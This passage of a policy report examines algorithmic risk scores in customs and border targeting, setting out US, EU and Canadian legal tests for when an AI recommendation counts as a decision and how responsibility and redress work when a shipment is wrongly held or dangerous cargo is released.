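A different Senegalese study found that an algorithm did better than officials' discretion at drawing up a tax roll. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) compared the two during the country's first digital property tax census. According to an account published by the World Bank, officials undervalued the wealth of the richest owners, so using the algorithm made the tax fairer. The researchers attribute the officials' weaker performance to limited knowledge, not collusion. Taxpayers who owed the tax did not mind whether an algorithm made the decision.

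The two results probably differ because of what the officials knew. A tax inspector may know a firm's business and its history of evasion, much of which is missing from the data. An official valuing many properties may know little about each one, while an algorithm can apply the same method to them all.

### How much discretion officers should have

The best argument for discretion is that officers sometimes have information the score lacks. A targeter can spot a clerical error behind a high score, or recognise a pattern from last week's seizure before anyone has written a rule about it. The Senegal audits show that this knowledge can matter more than the consistency of a simple score.

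The argument against officers' discretion is that it also leaves room for ignorance, inconsistency and bribery. CBP's targeting units interpreted the same exceptions differently, with no sign of dishonesty. In Madagascar, inspectors made the least use of good advice where the potential gains from corruption were greatest.

An officer can override the recommendation by examining a low-scoring shipment or by waiving the examination of a high-scoring one. A corrupt or careless waiver can let contraband through, so it makes sense to require a second person's approval for waivers but not for extra examinations. Extra examinations still need some oversight, because an officer could use them to harass a trader or extract a bribe.

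Agencies can also turn some discretion into rules. If targeters at many ports keep waiving shipments for the same good reason, headquarters can define an exception or change the rule that adds the points. Officers would then have more time for unusual cases, where their knowledge is most useful. But headquarters can spot these patterns only if targeters record their reasons consistently.

### Practices that the evidence supports

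The best evidence for showing officers reasons along with the score comes from Madagascar. The reasons should be specific enough to check. An inspector can check "Declared at $8 a chair, while similar chairs from this supplier cost $15 last month" more easily than "high risk of undervaluation". ATS already shows targeters which rules added points, but they may not know from a rule's name what evidence would confirm or dispel the suspicion.

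Officers should also record a reason both when they override a high score and when they follow it. If only overrides need an explanation, officers have an incentive to agree, and reviewers cannot tell whether they agreed after thinking it over or out of habit. Neither the Madagascar nor the Senegal experiments tested this requirement, so the argument for it relies on the gaps that GAO found and on officers' incentives. The requirement would add only modest work for CBP's high-risk maritime shipments. There are at most 320 a day nationwide, so spending two minutes on each would take less than 11 hours of staff time a day.

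The record should contain enough detail to reconstruct the decision. The known failures suggest what to include.

| Information to keep | Problem it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| The score and data at the time of the decision | A score that rises after release looks like a warning that officers ignored |
| The type of waiver and the specific reason | The agency cannot count or compare reasons |
| Who decided, who approved and who must record the result | Each officer assumes that another has made the entry |
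| The examination result, linked to the shipment | A completed examination appears to be missing |

The form needs a menu of reasons, which makes them easy to count, and space for a short comment so that reviewers can judge them. Reviewers should watch for identical comments on many shipments, which may mean that officers are filling in the form without thinking about each case.

Officers also need enough time to act on what they learn. Both kinds of advice in Madagascar made clearance take longer, partly because inspectors carried out more checks. Yet the bonus scheme at the main port rewarded speed as well as fraud detection and revenue. An agency that wants careful reviews should not penalise officers for the extra time these take, and should limit cases to the number its staff can research properly.

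Finally, someone outside the unit should review a random sample of decisions. Larger ports should contribute more cases, and waivers need their own sample because they are rare. Reviewers should also have some waived shipments examined before release. If 50 examinations find nothing, the violation rate among waived shipments could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. After 300 examinations with no violations, the upper limit falls to about 1%.

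Officers should not know in advance which decisions reviewers will pick, since inspectors in Madagascar scanned more when they saw a monitoring tag. Reviewers should check the outcome as well as the procedure, for instance by comparing the final customs value with an independent price. They also need the power to correct mistakes and refer suspected corruption for investigation, because an inspector who expects no consequences has little reason to fear a review.

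## Deciding when the law treats a recommendation as a decision

How much an officer contributes to a decision can also matter legally. Many safeguards for automated systems, such as testing before use, an explanation or a right of appeal, apply only if the software makes the decision or heavily influences it. If a risk score legally counts only as advice, the agency may not owe the importer any of these protections, even if its officers nearly always follow the score.

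In a hypothetical case, a container of office chairs arrives with a score of 75, above the high-risk threshold of 60, and the system automatically puts it on hold. A targeter looks at the record for two minutes, sees no grounds for a waiver and leaves the hold in place. Officers scan and unload the container and find only chairs. Formally, the targeter decided on the examination, but the container would also have been examined if the targeter had done nothing.

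### The "principal basis" test in the United States

The main US test comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies. Under its April 2025 memo M-25-21, a use of AI is "high-impact" when the output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety".

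The memo does not specify how much something must contribute to a decision to count as a principal basis for it. The previous administration's memo used the same phrase, and Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* argued in early 2025 that "a" principal basis need only be an important factor, not the predominant reason. On that reading, a decision can have several principal bases, and a score can be one of them even if the officer also consulted other records.

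The memo states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But a footnote adds that AI can form part of a process in a sensitive field without being high-impact, if its output does not "actually" serve as a principal basis. Having a human reviewer therefore doesn't settle whether a use is high-impact, and the agency has to judge how much the output contributed.

OMB also presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including enforcing trade restrictions and controls on shipping, detecting weapons in law enforcement, and assessing the risk of foreign nationals who want to enter the country. The presumption is limited because it covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision or action, and whether a recommendation does so is the point in dispute. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a use does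 not meet the definition. The agency must then publish a summary of the reasons, as far as the law and government policy allow.

The memo does not cover every risk score, because its definition of AI excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". That probably rules out a weight set like CBP's, however closely officers follow it. The memo covers learned models and states that no system is too simple to qualify. An equation that combines four fraud frequencies, using weights estimated from past declarations, could therefore count as AI, although it is hardly more complicated than a weight set whose points come from experts.

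#### What a high-impact label requires

For each high-impact use, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

- Test the system before use, in a way that reflects the results expected in the real world.
- Complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, its data and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
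- Monitor the system for declining performance and harmful effects.
- Train the people who use it to interpret its output.
- Ensure suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
- Give affected individuals a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
- Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

The first and third practices would have helped with CBP's 2011 weight set, which the agency launched without testing its accuracy. As long as a score is outside the definition, such testing depends on the agency's own policy and pressure from auditors.

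Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the practices, although agencies should still follow them where they can. A chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days.

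### How the Department of Homeland Security applied the test

DHS, CBP's parent department, published its inventory of AI uses in January 2026. It classed 51 of the active uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Many of the 46 belonged to CBP and to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which enforces immigration law inside the country.

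The department had thus exempted nearly half of the 97 uses that were high-impact or presumed to be. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 238 uses in total, including 83 at CBP. DHS classed 35 of the 86 law enforcement uses as high-impact.

These totals suggest that the new memo changed little. In its previous inventory, DHS had classed 39 of 158 active uses (25%) as affecting rights or safety, the equivalent category at the time. The share was the same in January 2026. The totals do not show whether the exemptions were correct.

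The department justified most of the 46 exemptions by saying that the technology supported a decision but was not its principal basis. One example is ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps ICE officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS said its outputs were "limited to normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format.

Even a system classed as high-impact could be used without all the safeguards. Since May 2025, CBP and ICE had been using Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records. DHS classed it as high-impact, but in January ICE had not finished the impact assessment or set up an appeal process.

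#### Is human review a reason for an exemption?

Critics object that DHS treats human review as an exemption. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, discusses CBP's surveillance towers, which scan the border with cameras and alert agents to what is probably a person. DHS exempted the towers on the grounds that the AI only sends alerts about what it detects. Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that the system also determines what agents don't see. Agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go.

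The same argument applies to cargo. Targeters may judge a shipment independently once they open its record, but they cannot study every shipment, and the score largely determines which ones they study.

The order in which OMB's requirements apply also supports the critics. Once a use is high-impact, an agency must follow seven practices, the fifth of which is human oversight. If that oversight also kept a use from counting as high-impact, an agency could provide it and avoid the other six practices.

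The department's reasoning has some basis, however. An alert that a person is near the border is different from a finding that the person crossed it illegally, and an agent who responds can check in person. If every output that prompted an investigation counted as high-impact, many ordinary search tools would too, and the category would no longer identify the uses that need the most care. The memo's footnote seems intended to prevent this.

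Froude goes further by arguing that nobody can review an AI output without being influenced by it. That may be true, but the test would be useless if any influence counted, since a principal basis has to be more than some influence. The Dutch experiments on automated advice also suggest that people do not follow a machine's advice more readily than a human expert's.

A more useful test would be what the reviewer can check and what happens if they do nothing. A reviewer who can compare a suspicious price with ten similar invoices has their own basis for the decision, but one who sees only a score of 75, and whose inaction leads to an examination, has little else to go on.

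The test is harder to apply when a decision draws on many sources of information. Just Security gives the example of ATS, which also receives the results of a CBP system that uses AI to select passengers for further scrutiny. An officer sees these results alongside other data, so it may be impossible to say how much any one output mattered. An agency could therefore add more AI to a process while making each output look less important.

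#### The revisions of July 2026

DHS updated the inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline for the minimum practices. The department filled in most of the missing information about safeguards but also reclassified some systems, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

| Use | Change | Explanation given |
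|---|---|---|
| CBP's mobile identity service for travellers | From high-impact to exempt | None, and CBP deleted the entries on risk management |
| A database of visa applicants | From high-impact to exempt | It serves as an advanced search function |
| A screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration | Raised to high-impact | None, but DHS described the safeguards |
| ICE's licence plate reader | From operational back to pilot | None, and ICE deleted the entries on safeguards |

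The justification for the visa database is that it is only a search function. Readers may disagree, since the tool has facial recognition, but they can examine the claim. CBP gave no justification for its change. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights campaign group, said that CBP "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it".

The licence plate reader had been operational since September 2025. Calling it a pilot could exempt it from the minimum practices, but only if its scale and duration are limited. ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", one of the department's clearest examples of a risk score for individuals. Since 2019, it had rated how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond, on a scale of one to five.

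In October 2026, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford concluded in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. Outsiders also have difficulty testing a classification by examining the systems themselves. When FedScoop requested CBP's technical summaries of two border AI tools in 2025, the agency released them with heavy redactions.

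### The "sole basis" ban and CBP's own directive

DHS has a second test, which is easier for an agency to satisfy. Its directive of January 2025 forbade staff to rely on AI outputs as the "sole basis" for law enforcement actions, civil enforcement actions or the denial of government benefits, as FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* reports. An officer could search mainly because of a score and still comply if there was some other reason too, and the ban does not specify how much the officer must add.

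The directive also banned improper profiling. This ban protected companies as well as people, since its wording, as quoted in CDO Magazine, covers "individuals or entities".

CBP issued its own rules, *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Artificial Intelligence Use and Reporting*, in September 2025. They set out how the agency must review, approve, track and monitor AI from planning to retirement. Staff must determine whether each use is high-impact, and complete an impact assessment for systems that affect civil rights, safety or access to services.

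Fast Company's *Here are Custom and Border Protection's rules for using AI* describes a CBP directive, possibly the same one, that the magazine obtained through a public records request. The directive repeats the sole-basis ban, requires special approval for "high-risk" AI, and requires staff to verify AI-generated content before acting on it. People who spoke to the magazine worried about several workarounds and whether anyone enforces the rules.

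A revised DHS AI directive took effect in September 2026. It mostly matches the 2025 version, but it lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on particular uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*). Bowman objected that the officer can grant waivers without an independent check by the department's privacy and civil rights staff, without telling Congress or the public, and without an expiry date.

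The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so a waiver of one of the seven minimum practices should still need the annual certification and public summary that OMB requires. But the sole-basis ban is the department's own rule, so those conditions would not apply to a waiver of it.

Under the new directive, DHS must also share its models across the department. Bowman warned that one office might adopt a model that another had reviewed for a different mission. A customs agency, for example, might assess a model for finding unpaid duty, where a false alarm leads to questions about an invoice, and later use it to choose containers for a full drug search. The weight of the score in the decision and the harm from a mistake could both change, so the first classification would no longer be reliable.

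### The European Union's AI Act

Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, the rules for a piece of software depend first on whether it is AI and then on what it is for. How much an officer relies on it matters less.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A scoring system that only checks conditions and adds up points seems to fit that exclusion.

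Some software built on hand-written knowledge still counts as AI, however, because the same recital includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" that infer conclusions from encoded knowledge. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example. A system like MYCIN, in which the conclusion of one rule feeds into another, could therefore be AI under the Act, while software that only adds up fixed weights in one step probably is not. A customs service whose software falls between the two would have to examine how it reaches a result.

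#### People and goods

Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. For border control, it includes AI that assesses the security, health or irregular migration risk posed by "a natural person" who intends to enter or has entered a member state. It also includes AI that helps officials examine visa and asylum applications. It does not list AI that assesses the risk of a shipment.

The law enforcement list also covers systems that assess people, such as AI that estimates how likely someone is to commit an offence. Recital 59 adds that systems meant for administrative proceedings by customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. A model that looks for undervalued chairs is therefore not high-risk, but one that profiles a named importer as a likely smuggler for a criminal investigation could be.

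The Act makes the same distinction in its bans. Article 5 prohibits using profiling or personality traits alone to predict whether a person will commit a crime. According to Recital 42, this ban does not affect tools that customs authorities use to predict where narcotics or illicit goods are, for example from known trafficking routes.

Article 6 contains an exemption that resembles the one in the US memo. A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so a border agency could not use it for a traveller score that does so just because an officer makes the final decision. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias.

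#### When the duties apply

The bans have applied since February 2025. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027 at the latest. An agency planning a new system therefore cannot safely rely on the original date.

The 2024 text gives public authorities longer, until August 2030, to bring high-risk systems that were already in use into compliance. For AI in the EU's large migration and border databases, the deadline is the end of 2030.

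### Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice

Other EU laws restrict automated decisions whether or not the software counts as AI. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has interpreted two of them in ways that matter for risk scores.

#### Passenger data

Case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), concerned the directive under which airlines give governments their booking records. Police units check the records against databases and preset criteria to find passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group had challenged the national law implementing the directive.

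The court upheld the directive but read it narrowly. Because the criteria must be "pre-determined", the court ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It was also concerned that people might be unable to find out why such a system had flagged them, which would make it hard to challenge the result in court.

This does not clearly forbid every learned model. If staff fit a model to old cases, review it and then leave it unchanged, its criteria are arguably set in advance. The concern about explanations would remain, especially for a model as complicated as DATE. A passenger model that updated automatically with each week's results would be much harder to defend.

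The court also required human review of every match, noting that reviews in 2018 and 2019 found at least five out of six people flagged by the automated comparison had been flagged in error. Member states must give reviewers clear criteria, make sure they keep records, and have authorities prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's. A cursory check would not meet this standard. The US sole-basis ban, by contrast, does not specify what a review must involve.

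#### Credit scores

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

In Case C-634/21, *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a German woman whose loan application had failed asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in broad terms but kept the details secret, and argued that it only supplied information, while its clients made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

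The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection for people refused a loan. The credit agency would owe no explanation because it had not refused the loan, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

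In customs, the same agency often calculates the score and acts on it, so there may be no such gap between two organisations. When authorities process data to fight crime, a separate directive with a similar rule applies instead of the GDPR. Still, the court's reasoning could extend to a customs officer who almost always follows a score, because the court looked at what the score did in practice rather than who formally made the decision.

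### Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Canada's federal government avoids much of this argument by covering recommendations in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019. The directive defines an automated decision system as technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so a system is covered even if an officer approves its result. The techniques it lists include rules-based systems as well as machine learning, so an agency cannot avoid the directive by writing its rules by hand.

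The directive is also limited to systems that contribute to an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, and it excludes national security systems. At first, it applied only to systems that agencies developed or bought after 1 April 2020.

The safeguards depend on the expected impact, which an agency estimates with a published questionnaire. Level I effects are minor and brief, while Level IV effects are severe and irreversible. The estimate covers the economic interests of businesses as well as the rights of individuals. The software may make the decision without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The directive's other requirements, such as testing for bias and explaining the result, apply even when a person makes the decision.

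### The office chairs under each test

The outcome for the container depends on which law applies and on whether the score came from written rules or a learned model.

| Test | Score from a weight set | Score from a learned model | Does the two-minute review matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US "principal basis" test | Probably not AI | Possibly high-impact | Not by itself |
| DHS "sole basis" ban | Probably not AI | Probably complies | Yes, it may be enough to comply |
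| EU AI Act | Probably not AI | AI, but not high-risk | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies only if the decision concerns a person | Applies only if the decision concerns a person | Perhaps not, if the targeter relies strongly on the score |
| Canada's directive | Probably covered | Probably covered | No |

The table omits the ruling on passenger data because that ruling concerns air travellers. If it applied to cargo, two minutes could be enough only if the targeter followed clear criteria and recorded the reasons.

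#### Is the score a principal basis for the examination?

If a learned model produced the score, there would be strong evidence that the score is a principal basis for the decision, because it triggers the hold and a targeter needs a reason to lift it. GAO notes that DHS guidance also places CBP's target of inspecting all high-risk cargo among the "most important and nonnegotiable requirements" for its scanners.

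CBP could answer that ATS is a "decision support tool", as DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update* calls it, and that targeters do their own research. That answer is convincing if the targeter found independent evidence against the shipment, but weak if they only found no reason to lift the hold, as with the office chairs.

This may soon be a practical question, because CBP is developing an AI called "Detective Border". Cooley's *White House Steps Up Trade Fraud Enforcement With AI* (2026) quotes the White House's promise that the AI will reveal "inconsistencies that no human could catch at scale". If officers could not have found an inconsistency themselves, it is hard to argue that the software played only a supporting role. They might still be able to verify the inconsistency afterwards, for example by asking for factory records.

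#### What counts as harm

Even if the score is a principal basis for a decision, the OMB memo covers it only if it also has a significant effect of a kind the memo lists. The memo includes effects on an "individual or entity", so companies are not excluded. The listed categories are civil rights, liberties and privacy; access to programmes and government services; health and safety; infrastructure and public safety; and strategic assets. A week's delay and a storage bill do not fit easily under any of them.

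Public safety is a better fit, because the score affects which containers officers check for weapons. The high-impact label might then apply because of the danger of missing a weapon, rather than the harm to an honest importer. The importer would benefit from the required testing, but the practice on appeals mentions only individuals.

The human-review argument is weakest for containers with low scores, because they can leave the port without any targeter reading the record. OMB's description of AI risks includes an application that "silently declines to take an action". An agency that assessed only the containers it holds would miss the larger number of cases in which the software effectively decides alone.

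#### People behind the cargo

The line between goods and people is not always clear. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, told CBP that although the agency claimed to use risk scores only on cargo, the "impact falls on individuals" (EPIC, 2019). The importer may be a sole trader, and a container may hold a family's furniture. A named person's past violations can also raise a shipment's score.

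The GDPR covers information about any identifiable individual, including a sole trader, but it does not generally protect companies. If the chairs belong to a sole trader who loses a contract because of the delay, the trader could argue under Article 22 that the hold significantly affected them and that the targeter relied strongly on the score. A limited company with the same score, review and loss could not use Article 22. It would have to rely on ordinary customs and administrative law, or on trade rules such as Article 7.4 of the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which forbids arbitrary discrimination whether a person or a program selected the goods.

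## Assigning responsibility and giving redress

An importer who loses weeks to a mistaken hold will want to know who caused it and who will pay, regardless of how the law classifies a risk score. The same questions arise when a dangerous shipment gets through. The two hypothetical cases below use the invented weights from earlier, with a high-risk threshold of 60.

### A false name match

The first case concerns the office chairs that a targeter left on hold after a two-minute review. The importer is a small company. The shipment scores 75 points, 50 of them for a possible watch-list match, because the Vietnamese manufacturer's name resembles a listed firm's. The container waits 15 days for a place at an examination station, and officers release the chairs three days after opening it.

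The targeter could have spotted the mistake because the manufacturer's address in the file differed from the one on the watch list. Whoever wrote the rule could have prevented it by requiring a second detail to match before the rule added all 50 points.

If officers rule out a match and the system doesn't record that, the next container from the same manufacturer will trigger the same match. The first false match may be an understandable mistake, but by the fifth, most of the fault lies with the agency because it has no way of learning from the previous four.

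Suppose the terminal stores the container free for four days and then charges $200 a day. Another 14 days of storage cost $2,800, and the examination adds $1,000. The importer pays the full $3,800 and may also lose a customer, while the rule author, the targeter and the agency pay none of it.

### A dangerous shipment released

Another container holds undeclared fireworks, which explode in a warehouse a week after the container is released. In one version, the shipment scored 25 and no targeter read its record. In the other, it scored 75, but a targeter wrongly concluded that a watch-list match was false and obtained a waiver.

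The smuggler is to blame whether the score was low or the inspection was waived. If the score was low, investigators should ask whether the data contained a warning sign and whether anyone had proposed a rule for it. There may have been none. A score that catches 60% of violations will miss the other 40% even if everyone does their job well. If the inspection was waived, investigators should look at what the targeter and the approving manager could see when they decided.

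| Who | How they could have prevented the false match | How they could have prevented the release | Records to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule author | Require a second matching detail | Add a rule for a known warning sign | Rule versions, tests and rejected proposals |
| Data supplier | File a full address and company number | Declare the goods truthfully | The original filing and every change |
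| Software vendor | Test the matching on similar names | Make sure new rules work after an update | Test reports and error logs |
| Targeter | Compare the two companies' details | Research the match before seeking a waiver | Searches, notes and the data on screen |
| Supervisor | Follow up on a long hold | Reject a poorly supported waiver | Reports on old holds, and approvals |
| Agency | Keep a list of matches that officers have ruled out | Inspect some low-scoring shipments at random | Counts of false matches, and random inspection results |

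The vendor's responsibility may be the hardest to establish. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) found that DHS had developed only 5% of its listed AI uses entirely in-house. Only 16% of the uses involving contractors came with performance information. Without test results from the time of purchase, an agency may be unable to tell whether the software failed or its own staff chose the wrong settings.

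The injured workers, the warehouse owner and their insurers bear the cost of the explosion. They can sue the smuggler, who may have disappeared. Suing the government is difficult because US law bars most claims over officials' policy choices. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this bar to aviation regulators who had checked only some aspects of an aircraft's design. The bar would probably also cover CBP's choice not to examine low-scoring cargo.

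Under *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the bar does not apply if an official ignored a specific mandatory instruction. The victims would have a better chance if the shipment scored 75 and officers neither examined nor waived it, but would still have to show that the government owed them a duty of care. Federal law generally protects individual employees from such lawsuits, so a careless targeter is more likely to lose their job than to pay damages.

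### The moral crumple zone

After an explosion, the targeter and manager who signed a waiver could receive more than their share of the blame, because the rule behind a low score may have no one's name on it.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when something goes wrong in an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

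One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the aircraft handed control to the pilots. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and the plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. But Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft. Neither pilot could tell from the controls what the other was doing, either.

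The autopilot had met its certification standard, which required only that it give the pilots enough time to take over, so officially, only the pilots could have failed. Similarly, in the false name match, the rule added its 50 points as its author intended, so the targeter seems to be the only one who made a mistake.

Elish expects operators to be wrongly blamed mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident, and does not claim that they always take the blame. When a software error in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already identified the cause. Elish's argument therefore fits the fireworks case better than a delayed shipment of chairs.

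Her evidence comes from a few well-known accidents and the press coverage of them. It shows that misplaced blame can happen, but not how often it does or whether it is common in customs.

#### Should the officer answer for the decision?

Unlike the technicians in the Therac-25 case, a targeter can check the system's work. CBP gives targeters research tools and lets them seek waivers or order extra examinations. In *Privacy Act of 1974* (2010), the rule that exempted much of ATS from privacy rights, the Department of Homeland Security told critics that any legal action results from a trained officer's "hands-on interaction" with the person or cargo. If officers have this power, they should answer for how they use it. Excusing them would also let corrupt officers, like those in Madagascar, avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

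Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because machines cannot be accountable to society in the same way. US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. Targeters usually have more time than the pilots of Flight 447 did and can ask colleagues for help.

A targeter's blame for a mistake should depend on whether they had a real chance to find it. At two minutes a record, a targeter gets through 240 records in an eight-hour shift. If managers set that pace and the screen shows only "possible match", the managers are mainly responsible for what the targeter misses. If the screen shows both addresses and the targeter has time to compare them, failing to do so is the targeter's own mistake. The agency should therefore log workloads and screen layouts as well as decisions.

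### Who pays for examinations and delay

eCFR's *Title 19*, the online edition of the US customs regulations, requires importers to pay for transporting goods to an examination and preparing them for it, unless it takes place at the government's own "public stores". There is no exception for goods that turn out to be lawful. Many examinations take place at centralized examination stations, which the eCFR defines as privately operated facilities. The fee ranges from $80 to more than $1,000, according to Flexport's *Customs Exam Fee*, a freight forwarder's guide.

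Importers can face large storage charges when an inspection delays their cargo. *Hold up* (Szakonyi, 2026) reports that a federal inspection of one container for the glass importer Saverglass took 17 days and delayed nine other containers on the same bill of lading. The company had to pay nearly $45,000 to get all ten released and is disputing the charges.

The Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates ocean shipping, judges storage charges and late-return fees for equipment by whether they encourage cargo to move. In December 2022, a committee of shippers asked it to cap these charges at 25% of the normal rate during government holds, and to allow no charges if the hold ended within the free period. The Federal Maritime Commission (2023) replied that it had considered similar limits before and adopted none. It said it would continue to judge charges individually and could consider whether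 the importer had caused the problem, for example through incomplete paperwork.

Importers' position has since improved. In June 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the Commission's ruling against a carrier that had charged a trucker for returning equipment late while the port was closed. The fees were unreasonable because they could not have made the trucker return the equipment sooner, according to MarineLink's *FMC Decision Upheld That Detention Fees During Port Closure Are Unfair* (2026). The Commission's chairman, Laura DiBella, told Szakonyi that government holds resemble port closures "in key respects".

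Terminal operators disagree, and their association argues that importers are responsible for satisfying customs and that the free period gives them a reasonable time to do so. It also says that containers left at a terminal disrupt its work more than equipment returned late does. The appeals court ruled only on late returns, so the dispute over storage is not settled.

The importer of the chairs has a good case against the charge, because no charge could have made the container move sooner. But cancelling it would leave the terminal or carrier with the cost, and they did not cause the hold either. They would probably raise their prices, which would spread the cost of false alarms across all importers. That seems fairer than making one unlucky company pay, but it gives CBP no reason to reduce false alarms.

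An agency that ignores importers' costs will examine too many shipments. Suppose a missed violation does $50,000 of harm, and a false alarm costs CBP $500 in officers' time and the importer $3,800. If CBP counts only its own costs, an examination is worthwhile when the chance of a violation is above about 1%. If it also counts the importer's, the threshold rises to about 8%.

#### Damaged goods

In the Eighth Circuit's *Manfred Goodman, Appellant, v. United States of America, Appellee* (1993), a man sought $43,108.15 from the government, saying that workers supervised by customs had damaged his belongings while unloading and reloading a container. The court held that a routine inspection is a "detention" of goods by customs officers, and it dismissed the claim because the law bars damages arising from such detention.

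It relied on a 1984 case, *Kosak v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a claim for property damaged in customs custody. One of the three appeal judges dissented, arguing that inspection differs from detention and that Congress had mentioned only detention.

The Department of Justice's *Bramwell v. Bureau of Prisons* mentions that the law now has an exception for property seized for forfeiture. This exception would not help someone whose goods officers only inspected, but the owner may still have a claim against a private company that handled the goods.

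### Challenging the hold

US courts give officers wide freedom to search at the border. In *United States v. Flores-Montano* (2004), the Supreme Court held that officers could remove and take apart a car's fuel tank without suspicion. The customs regulations also let port directors examine any goods they think need examining. An importer therefore has little chance of winning a case over why software selected its container.

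The regulations offer more protection against long detentions:

1. Once the goods are ready for officers to view, CBP has five business days to release or detain them.
2. If CBP does not release them, it must send a notice within another five business days. The notice must give the specific reason, the expected length of the detention and any information that could speed up a decision.
3. CBP must decide within 30 days of the goods' presentation whether they may enter the country. If it does not, the law treats them as refused.
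4. The importer can file a protest. If CBP does not answer within 30 days, the protest counts as denied.
5. The importer can then go to court. Unless CBP proves that it had good cause for not reaching a decision, the court must grant suitable relief, such as ordering the goods' release.

Even an importer who protests immediately may have to wait about 60 days to go to court, not counting the time the goods spend in an unopened container. The hold on the chairs lasted 18 days, but CBP never had to send a notice or give a reason because officers released them three days after opening the container.

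These rules do not apply when CBP detains goods on behalf of another agency that decides whether they may enter. Seizure also changes how an importer can challenge CBP's action. In a 2014 case about clothing shipments that contained more garments than the invoices listed, the Court of International Trade said it had no jurisdiction over challenges to the seizure.

### Seeing and correcting the data

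ATS keeps a record of which rules produced each score, which is what the importer of the chairs would need to see. The Privacy Act normally lets people see and correct federal records about themselves, but the government has exempted much of ATS because it is a law enforcement system. Under a 2012 notice from the Department of Homeland Security, people can request their airline booking records and the security filings that importers submit, but they cannot see the targeting rules or how their own data matched those rules.

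A sole trader could therefore find a misspelled address in a filing but not learn about a false watch-list match. The Privacy Act gives companies no access rights, but they can see their own account information in CBP's online filing system, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Commercial Environment (ACE) Modernization* (2023).

An error is even harder to correct if it comes from another database. ATS holds the official version of importers' security filings, but it also copies or looks up information in many other databases, including the terrorist watch list, according to DHS. In its 2010 rule, the department told people to seek corrections at the source database. That advice does little to help an importer who does not know which database produced the match. ATS can keep its official records for up to 15 years, so an uncorrected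 mistake could affect many shipments.

#### The traveller redress programme

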